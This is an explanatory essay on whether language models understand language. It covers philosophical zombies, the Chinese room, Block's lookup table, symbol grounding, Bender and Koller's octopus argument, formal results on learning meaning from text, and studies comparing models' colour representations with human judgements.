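# Seeming generally intelligent without grounded competence: the zombie and brittleness arguments about language models

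## What it means to seem generally intelligent without understanding

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Such models write essays, pass examinations and produce working computer code, so some researchers discuss them as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An old objection in philosophy is that a system might do well on almost every task people set it and still have no dependable grasp of what it is talking about. "Zombie AGI" is an informal label for such a system, with no standard definition. The zombie argument, in this sense, is the claim that a system could behave as if generally intelligent while understanding nothing. Critics often also predict brittleness, meaning a sharp loss of performance after a change that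 should not matter to anyone who understood the task.

Language models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, and then failed to apply it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the textbook that reports this finding, adds that no person able to give the definition would fail in those ways. Children can finish such rhymes long before they can define the pattern. The failure alone doesn't show whether the models repeated the definition without understanding it or understood it but failed for an incidental reason, such as having encountered words only as spellings and never as sounds.

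### How language models learn, and how newer systems differ

A text-only language model learns from text and nothing else. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, in an example from Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens w₁, w₂, … the quantity to minimise is

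L = −Σ log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), summed over n = 1 to N.

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the correct token adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the total. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

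The formula has no term for truth or for any object outside the text. It also doesn't specify how a network lowers its loss, which might be by memorising passages or by picking up whatever regularities made those passages likely. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this point about the well-known description of language models as systems that stitch together word sequences by probability. The description is trivially correct as an account of the task, but as an account of the method it is a substantive claim that needs evidence.

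The leading systems of 2026 are no longer text-only. Multimodal models train on images, sound or video as well as text. Reasoning models are trained further by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results lead the model to write out long working before it answers. Agents combine a model with a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly during a task. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets feedback on its own action. As van Duijn and colleagues note, this feedback mostly arrives as more text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on the record. Still, an argument that assumes models train only on text applies to these systems only in part.

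### Two kinds of zombie

In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a person that behaves exactly like one but experiences nothing. It pulls its foot back from a sharp object, for example, but feels no pain. Robert Kirk discussed such beings in 1974, and David Chalmers made them famous in 1996 when he used them to argue against the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical.

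Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, use the term "semantic zombie" for an entity that behaves just as a sentient being would but has no mechanism of reference, so its words refer to nothing. It can type "the kettle is boiling" with no link of any kind to kettles. At least in theory, an entity can lack feeling without lacking reference, since a machine might keep track of a real kettle through a camera and feel nothing. The zombie argument about AI concerns the lack of reference.

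Gomes and Shyam also argue that the philosophers' reasoning is difficult to apply to meaning. The experience-free zombie is possible only if experience isn't needed to produce behaviour. It is much harder to assume the same about meaning, because the usual reason for crediting anyone with a mental representation of kettles is that it explains what they do and say about kettles. Stipulating a system that gets everything right but represents nothing therefore assumes the conclusion. This seems correct for a system that behaves perfectly, but real models make mistakes, and a critic can at least try to argue from those.

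Whether a language model understands depends on how understanding is defined. *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment about Z, an open-source chatbot that performs only mathematical operations on its input. Z excels on every existing language test and any that anyone will ever devise, apparently without experience. People who say Z understands are using a functional definition, on which a system understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. By this definition, a chess engine understands chess. People who say Z doesn't understand also require consciousness. Further tests couldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept that Z would excel on them.

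A position between these is that the answer depends on how Z works inside, not on whether it is conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that the description of Z rules out the suspicious ways of working. A system that memorised its answers would fail somewhere, because a memorised list is finite and language is not. A system that relied on accidental correlations would fail wherever the correlation broke. Z never fails, so it works in neither of these ways. The reply works for Z but hardly applies to actual models, which have passed a finite number of tests and do fail some. What produces their right answers remains an open question, and the semantic version of the zombie argument is largely an answer to it.

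### Searle's Chinese room

The most cited argument that behaviour is not enough for understanding is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate it, such a program could answer no, even though that isn't stated in the story.

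Searle imagined himself doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, they call one batch a story, another the questions, and his replies the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers match a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. He concluded that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

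The "systems reply" to Searle is that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese, and the man is only one component of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he understands no Chinese, no part of him does either.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because a whole can lack a property that one of its parts has. A person can be unaware of his blood sugar level, for example, even though a process inside him responds to it very precisely. Searle also argued that even if we grant that the man contains a Chinese-processing subsystem, it clearly differs from the English-speaking one. The English speaker knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem has only rules about which shape follows which. The dispute is then about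 reference, and specifically about whether relations among symbols could ever connect them to things. This is known as the symbol grounding problem.

The Chinese room is poor support for predictions that a system without understanding will perform badly, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are flawless. The argument also mixes the two zombies. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote a later statement in which Searle says the argument shows that a program is insufficient "for consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the property thoughts and words have of being about something).

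### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's thought experiment is more specific about a machine's internal workings. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal inputs. Block imagines every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite set. A large team with unlimited money and patience picks out all the strings that read as conversations in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores these strings. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on for the hour.

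Block's machine passes any conversation test of a fixed length, but he gave it the intelligence of a toaster because all the wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a view he called psychologism.

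Could anyone build it? Take a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an exchange of only 100 words. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe is estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁷⁰ would remain. Block considered a similar objection and, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences per hour, calculated that there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour-long conversation. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports that, given the information capacity of space and time, a memorising machine could pass such a test only if it lasted no more than a few seconds.

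So no language model is Block's machine. Llama 2 trained on about 29 tokens for every parameter, too many for it to store a copy of the text, let alone the conversations nobody has yet had, so it has to compress. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model assigns probability p, so the training loss, with logarithms to base 2, is exactly the length of the compressed text. Reducing the loss therefore means compressing the text further.

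Compression is compatible with a wide range of mechanisms, some of them crude. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of an English–French translator that files words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has stored "kitten" with *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it finds that "kitten" shares the most pairs and answers *chaton*, which is a reasonable guess. But the same rule would translate "kitchen" as *chaton*. The system generalises, and it is brittle in the way critics describe. The paper still counts its stored letter patterns as representations, which suggests that being more than a lookup table is a fairly easy standard for a model to meet.

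Models also memorise a lot. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned the labels of millions of randomly labelled examples, which had no underlying principle to learn. They propose treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that researchers need evidence to reject for each ability. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes, with some qualifications, that models do more than approximate table lookup. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as potentially using a hierarchy of mechanisms. If so, whether a model understands may depend on the task.

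The arithmetic does not undermine Block's conceptual point, because he claimed only that his machine was logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. He did speculate that a smaller table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary person. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rejects such proposals and insists that the table be exhaustive. This seems a fair demand, because a machine that also relies on tricks is not obviously as stupid as a list. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the conceptual point itself, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

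Rapaport (2026) raises a more practical objection in *Has AI Succeeded?*. We credit other people with intelligence based on what they say and do, without inspecting their neurons, and he sees no reason to judge machines differently. But with a language model, unlike a person, we often have to wonder whether it has memorised several trillion words, possibly including the questions we are about to ask. That is a good reason to care how it produces its answers.

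### Separate claims inside one argument

Critics of language models often run several claims together, and evidence for one of them can pass for evidence for the rest. At least four need separate treatment:

- The words a model produces refer to nothing, because it has met words only in the company of other words.
- Even if its words do refer, a model that has never seen or heard anything lacks the sensory part of concepts such as "red" or "shrill".
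- Without a body, or at least without acting and meeting the consequences, a system cannot acquire or correct a real grasp of the world.
- These lacks show up as brittleness.

Any of these could be true while others are false. For example, a person blind from birth can talk about red things and refer to them without the visual content. A camera supplies images but no ability to act. A coding agent can act on files and learn of its errors without a body or eyes.

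The brittleness argument combines two claims, that models are brittle and that they are brittle because they lack contact with the world. A result reported by van Duijn and colleagues shows why the second claim needs its own evidence. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a probable sentence and in 13% when it was an improbable one. This is clearly brittle, but deciphering doesn't require eyes, hands or experience of the world. The more likely cause is the training objective, which rewards probable text. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still varies with the probability of the answer.

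### Competence, performance and three levels of evidence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the wording of the question, and a model may fail for similarly incidental reasons. For example, GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", and Millière and Buckner think this quirk explains much of language models' difficulty with long arithmetic. Comparisons between humans and models can also be unfair, as when the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

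Success is no more conclusive, because different methods can produce it. In an example from *Representation in large language models*, Maha is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. She arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, in her head or on her phone, tried every road in turn, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happened to lead to the school. We would need to observe more trips, from other starting points or with a road closed, to judge some of these explanations unlikely, and even then the evidence would be indirect.

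For this reason, van Duijn and colleagues separate three levels of evidence, which they illustrate with a standard psychological test. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The person taking the test must say where Maxi will look for it.

The behavioural level is the model's answer, which researchers can collect from any system and compare with human answers. But the model may answer "blue" either because it tracked Maxi's belief or because its training data included this famous test and its solution.

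At the representational level, researchers examine activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers as it processes text. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those numbers. For example, they record the activations for many stories, label each story with where a character believes an object is, and train the probe on some of the stories. If the probe then predicts the labels for stories it has not seen, the activations carry that information. A powerful probe can mislead, because it may learn to solve the task itself instead of finding a solution already in the model. A model may also carry information it never uses.

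Mechanistic evidence addresses that last problem through intervention. Researchers take the part of the activations that seems to encode Maxi's belief, change it from blue to green, and leave the rest alone. If the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoded belief probably helps produce the answer.

Van Duijn and colleagues regard representational and mechanistic evidence as the strongest and scarcest evidence for claims about machine cognition. It requires access to a model's parameters, which confines most outside researchers to small models and narrow tasks. Developers can study their own largest models, but others have trouble replicating the results. The textbook finds almost no such evidence for agents studied while they interact with tools or with one another. Claims that these newer systems do or do not understand what they are doing therefore rest mostly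 on behaviour.

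## Whether text alone can connect words to things

The Chinese room leaves open how symbols could come to mean anything to the system that uses them. The words in a book have meaning only because readers supply it, and Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, thought the same was true of the symbols in a computer program. He asked how a system could learn meanings for its symbols that do not depend on a person interpreting them.

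### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that every definition leads only to more characters. He thought this would be difficult but possible for a person who already has a language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, helped by word frequencies, by guesses about what an ancient culture would have written about, and above all by their own experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he believed a purely symbolic program is in that position. In a footnote, he extended the claim to all of Chinese literature, which makes it relevant to language models, whose training text is much more like a library than a dictionary.

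*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) combines Harnad's dictionary with Searle's Chinese room and concludes that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols. But the two thought experiments address different questions. Searle gives a man rules that already produce perfect answers and asks whether he understands those answers, whereas Harnad asks where understanding could come from.

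Harnad's answer starts from perception. A system would first form internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which would let it tell one view from another. It would then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. He suggested a neural network for this step, trained with feedback about the correct names. Once "horse" and "stripes" are linked to what they name, "zebra" can get its meaning from the description "horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Most words therefore don't need a direct link to what they name, as long as some words have one.

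The grounding problem may still apply to language models, even though Harnad exempted neural networks from it. He defined a symbol system as one that manipulates arbitrary tokens by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he listed freedom from the grounding problem among their advantages. But he had in mind networks that learn names from sensory input, so his exemption doesn't help much with a network that receives only text, which has the same evidence as the person with the dictionary. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, also notes that Harnad was aiming only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's criticism covered neural networks too. The title refers to the equivalent question for language models, which is how the vectors (lists of numbers) inside a network could be about anything.

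Harnad connected grounding with brittleness. He described programs that answer sensible questions about a scene but turn out not to "know" that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room, a kind of error he thought people do not make. In another footnote, however, he wrote that grounding is a problem for explaining minds, not for AI in general. Engineers would have no reason to demand meaning if ungrounded symbols gave them all the performance they wanted. Harnad suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but his argument doesn't imply that an ungrounded system must fail.

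### Bender and Koller's argument

*To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay by Julian Michael, traces the current debate to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The fullest statement of the sceptical side came from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. Form is whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. What lies outside is the speaker's communicative intent, for example to inform someone of a fact or to get a window opened.
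2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that e can convey. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

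The first two premises do not establish the conclusion on their own, because data can carry information about things they do not contain. Astronomers, for example, work out the composition of stars from their light. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which Bender and Koller support mostly with thought experiments.

In the best known of these, A and B are English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. Small talk goes well, since it depends on little beyond the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what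 "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build a catapult, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say that O has no idea what she means, and that A would discover the deception if she survived. They attribute O's earlier success largely to A, who assumed that someone meant something by each English sentence and interpreted it accordingly.

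Bender and Koller's programming example removes some of the vagueness of ordinary conversation. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model never sees a program run or any record of inputs and outputs. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the output. In a similar example, a model gets a large body of English text and a separate collection of photographs, with nothing to connect them, and must say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, but argue that they are unfair because of what the training left out.

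Bender and Koller acknowledge that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether other code gives the right result. This complicates their Java example, because a line stating that a function should return 4 when given 2 records an input and an output. They reply that a learner could use such lines only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, in which case it would already have partial grounding. This reply is weak because a model that predicts the next token has to predict the expected result in a unit test like any other token. It will do so better if it can work out what the function returns, and nobody needs to tell it that the line is a test. If lines of text can provide partial grounding, the second premise is false of real training data.

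Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They accepted that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with images, or from text labelled with how one passage relates to another. So multimodal models, and models trained further on human judgements, fall outside the argument as they stated it.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical position its best-known label, the "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning. A model might compute its answers in a more sophisticated way than this label suggests and still have no link to the things its words name.

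### Predictions about behaviour

Bender and Koller expected O's use of language to diverge eventually from that of a grounded speaker, and they expected any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. To illustrate this, they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a text-only model with 774 million parameters. Its first five completions included advice that A should punch the bear, run to the store, and later give the bear all of the sticks; that she should place the sticks over her head, which would stop her heart and remove her fear; and that she should strap them to her chest and run. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

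The prediction about arithmetic proved wrong within the year. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict text, but had more than 200 times as many parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost without error when its prompt included some worked examples. Chatbots today typically answer the bear prompt with the advice wilderness guides usually give, such as backing away without running, looking as large as possible, and using the sticks to fend the bear off if it attacks. Their answers are a less clean test of what can be learned from text prediction alone, because developers now train chatbots in other ways too.

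GPT-3 succeeded with no more contact with the world than GPT-2 had, so lack of contact cannot be what stopped GPT-2 from adding three and five. Bender and Koller had said that the amount of form was irrelevant to their point, but it was decisive for this task. In the bear story, O had only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has read a great deal about bears. This makes good advice easier for the model to produce but also less impressive, since the model may be repeating a guide.

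None of this refutes the claim about meaning. If meaning is a relation between words and things outside language, a model that gives good advice about bears may still lack that relation, much as a book about bears does. Bender and Koller had already accepted a similar possibility for translation. They wrote that if systems trained without any paired sentences became as accurate as those trained with them, the surprising conclusion might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about arithmetic or any other task that models learn to do.

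If a lack of meaning is compatible with any level of performance, it cannot explain poor performance. This is a problem for the brittleness argument, which depends on such explanations, but not for the zombie argument. One narrow prediction remains, which is that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A text-only model can't either, though this is partly simply because it cannot see them.

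In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still treats models like ChatGPT as ungrounded, but asks why they perform so much better than one would expect. His position is consistent with separating the two claims.

### What assertions can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the dispute about unit tests mathematically. It defines an assertion as a statement that two expressions have the same value in a given context. The paper describes a hypothetical learner that can choose any two expressions and any context and find out whether the values match. This stands in for unlimited code written by programmers who mostly assert things that are true. The learner must represent every expression internally so that comparing two representations, with no further questions, always shows correctly whether the expressions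 have the same value in a given context. The paper calls this emulation.

The learner can do this if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In arithmetic, for example, "2+6" has the value 8 in any sum. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and tests whether each has the same value as the expression. The position of the first match becomes the expression's representation. The search always ends, because it reaches the expression itself if no earlier string matches. For both "2+6" and "4+4" the search stops at "8", so they get the same representation. Expressions with different values always get different representations.

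*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) provides some experimental support for the role of transparency. Language models trained on expressions in a strongly transparent logical language could consistently compare and evaluate those expressions. This ability fell substantially when the transparency was removed and everything else stayed the same.

Most languages are not transparent, because some of their expressions, such as the variable "x" in a program or the word "she" in English, take their values from context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programming languages for which no finite number of questions is enough for a learner to emulate the language. Each language has a function that returns True if a number n is less than a hidden number m, which may be any whole number or infinity. To emulate the language, the learner has to determine when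 the function returns True.

Suppose the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000 and the function was true each time. It would get these answers if m were infinite, but also if m were 1,001, in which case the function becomes false from n = 1,001 onwards. The learner therefore forms the same representations for both languages and must be wrong about one of them. However many questions it asks, some larger finite m would give the same answers as an infinite one. The task is uncomputable in the sense that no algorithm can emulate every language in the family.

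The result depends on strict assumptions: the learner knows nothing about m in advance, must be right in every context however long, and receives only same-or-different answers. If we cap n at a million, the learner can find the relevant boundary in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code.

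Grounding would also not obviously help. A learner that could run the programs would see "True" for each n it tried, which it already knew from the assertions. It would also have to stop testing at some point, and could not distinguish an infinite m from one slightly beyond its last test. The theorem appears to be about the limits of finite evidence in general, so it only modestly supports a claim about text in particular.

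### Recovering entailment from probabilities

More optimistically, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

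Their simplest case is a speaker who picks at random from the sentences she believes to be true. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

To see why, let A be "John has at least one cat" and B be "John has at least two cats". Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and that the speaker can only say A, say B or stop. If John has no cats, she can only stop. If he has one, she says A or stops, each with probability 1/2. If he has two or three, each of the three options has probability 1/3. Averaging over the four situations gives

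p(BA) = p(BB) = ¼ (1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.056

p(AB) = ¼ (1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.056

p(AA) = ¼ (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.118.

B entails A, since p(BA) equals p(BB), but A does not entail B, since p(AB) is smaller than p(AA). p(AB) is smaller because in the situation with one cat, the speaker can say A twice but never A and then B.

Nobody talks like this, so Merrill and colleagues extended the proof to speakers who try to be informative and brief. They call them Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. With $ marking the end of a text, the test becomes

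p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The right-hand side compares saying y a second time with stopping. Repeating y tells the listener nothing new, so this ratio depends only on how much effort y takes to say. If the ratio is the same when y follows x, then y adds nothing to x either, so x entails y.

The proof assumes that speakers say what they believe, that listeners absorb everything they hear, and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. The last assumption is hard to meet because the test uses p(yy), the probability of someone saying the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetitions are so rare that ordinary training does little to make a model's estimates of them accurate. Merrill and colleagues calculated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word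 sentences would require about 10¹⁷. They recovered entailment at better than chance from simple statistical models of an artificial language, but that language had only seven utterances and three possible situations.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) later tried a version of the test on neural language models and natural sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, probably because human writers repeat and explain themselves more than Gricean speakers do. Merrill and colleagues had already named this as a weakness of their assumptions, since real speakers add redundancy in case the listener misunderstands.

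These results weaken Bender and Koller's third premise. People's concern with truth and relevance leaves traces in their writing that a learner can in principle use to recover part of semantics. The sceptic can answer that entailment is a relation between sentences, so a model with no connection to cats could learn that having two cats entails having one.

### What makes words refer

About half of the NLP researchers surveyed in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the disagreement is about what meaning is, and the main replies to the sceptics each rely on a different theory of meaning.

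*Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) identifies meaning with conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. This is plausible for words such as "justice" or "if", which do not name anything one could point to. A model that had learned how such concepts relate to each other would have much of their meaning. Bender and Koller reject this view because they think relations within language leave out its main function, which is to convey intents about something outside language.

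Another, more technical objection is that a pattern of relations may fit more than one subject matter. If a text contains only true additions, such as 2 + 6 = 8, every statement stays true when each numeral names the corresponding negative number, so a reader cannot tell from the text which numbers it is about. Including multiplication excludes this reinterpretation, because 2 × 2 = 4 would mean under it that (−2) × (−2) = −4, which is false. More varied text therefore narrows the possibilities, but it is much harder to say whether ordinary text narrows them to one, and the conceptual role theory does not guarantee that it does.

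Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may inherit their reference from human speakers. They draw on a philosophical tradition in which a word is thought to refer partly because of its history in a community. Hilary Putnam, who helped found this tradition, said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he used it as part of a community in which some people could tell the difference. The text a model is trained on has the same kind of history, which leads back to people who dealt with elms.

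The usual objection is that Putnam intended to use the word "elm" as others do, and a model may have no such intentions. This is a gap in the analogy, though it is unclear how much intention is needed. Inheriting reference would mean that a model is not a semantic zombie, but it would not make the model competent, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to identify one.

Mollo and Millière offer a more demanding account in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. On the theories they favour, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Functions come from a history of selection or learning. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for pumping it. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, so the model's states may not acquire any function that involves the world. Later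 training in which people reward true answers is more likely to give them one. A state that tracks where Paris is might then survive because it led to correct answers about Paris. Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models can meet the condition, and that access to images or having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

A sceptic can respond that human raters reward answers that look right, so the state's function may be only to satisfy raters. This objection has some force when raters cannot check the facts, but when they can, the most reliable way to satisfy them is to be right. In any case, Bender and Koller could accept much of this account, since training on human judgements is not training on form alone.

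Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that the grounding problem applies to language models. The problem assumes that words get their meaning by standing for things. If meaning instead consists in the norms that govern how people use words, a model needs only to use "elm" correctly, without a separate link between the word and elms. Bender and Koller agree that meaning is connected with use, but by "use" they mean what people do with language in the world, not how words are distributed in a corpus. Making a promise, for example, involves more than producing the sentence at an appropriate moment, because the speaker then owes something to someone. A text-only model probably cannot take on obligations, but most uses of "elm" do not require it to.

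In *Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models*, Pavlick (2023) argues that it is too early to rule out grounding on principle, and that we should treat it as an empirical question about what is inside the models. A sceptic can reply that no experiment will reveal whether a model has meaning until we agree on what meaning is. The sceptic is right about Bender and Koller's first premise, which is a definition, but their third premise is a factual claim about how much a learner can get from text. Researchers can test that claim by comparing what models represent with how things are.

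## What models learn about the senses from text, and what images add

Most people who write about the world can see, hear and touch it, so their writing contains a lot of information about how things look, sound and feel. Someone who read enough of it might work out that orange is closer to red than to blue without ever having seen a colour. Part of the case against language models is that a system with no senses must lack the sensory part of concepts such as "red" or "shrill". This claim is easier to test than the one about reference, because psychologists have long measured how people judge colours, tones and tastes, and researchers can ask a model the same questions.

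### Comparing distances between concepts

A model's "red" is a long list of numbers, so we can compare it with a person's only indirectly, by looking at how each relates to other colours. Representational similarity analysis does this by measuring how far apart concepts are in one system and checking whether the same concepts are near or far apart in the other. The distances can come from people's ratings of how different two colours look and, for a model, from the vectors it computes for the colour words.

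Here is a small example with four colours. All the numbers are invented.

| Pair | Distance for people | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 0.30 |
| green–blue | 4 | 0.20 |
| orange–green | 6 | 0.45 |
| red–blue | 7 | 0.40 |
| red–green | 8 | 0.50 |
| orange–blue | 9 | 0.60 |

The two scales have nothing in common, so we compare only the order. From smallest to largest, people's distances rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the model's distances for the same pairs rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 6. One measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, takes every two rows of the table and asks whether people and the model agree on which distance is larger. Six rows give 15 such comparisons. People and the model agree on 13 and disagree on 2, so

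τ = (13 − 2) / 15 ≈ 0.73.

Another measure, Spearman's ρ, uses the difference d between the two ranks of each pair. Here four of the differences are 1 and two are 0, so with n = 6 pairs

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89.

Both measures are 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. But they give different values for the same data, so a τ from one study is not directly comparable with a ρ from another.

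The distances between colours also don't reveal which colour is which. If we gave a colour wheel a quarter turn, the distances would stay the same, but red would be in the wrong place. So a high score shows that a model has the structure of a sense, but not whether its "red" refers to red.

### Colours and directions in text-only models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to English colour words. They used data from an earlier study in which 51 people named 330 colour chips in their own words. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. Abdou and colleagues represented each word by the average position of the chips that shared that name, and kept the 18 most common words. They then fed sentences containing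 each word to text-only models and averaged the resulting vectors.

The agreement was weak but probably not due to chance. On sentences taken from the web, BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, reached a τ of 0.26 at its best layer, and a similar model called ELECTRA reached 0.25 at its best. When the researchers shuffled which colour word went with which point, no correlation was statistically significant. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of "violet" included "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the furthest included "olive" and "black". The agreement came from broad groupings like these, not from the exact order within them. An older method called fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, so much of the information seems to come from which words people use near each other.

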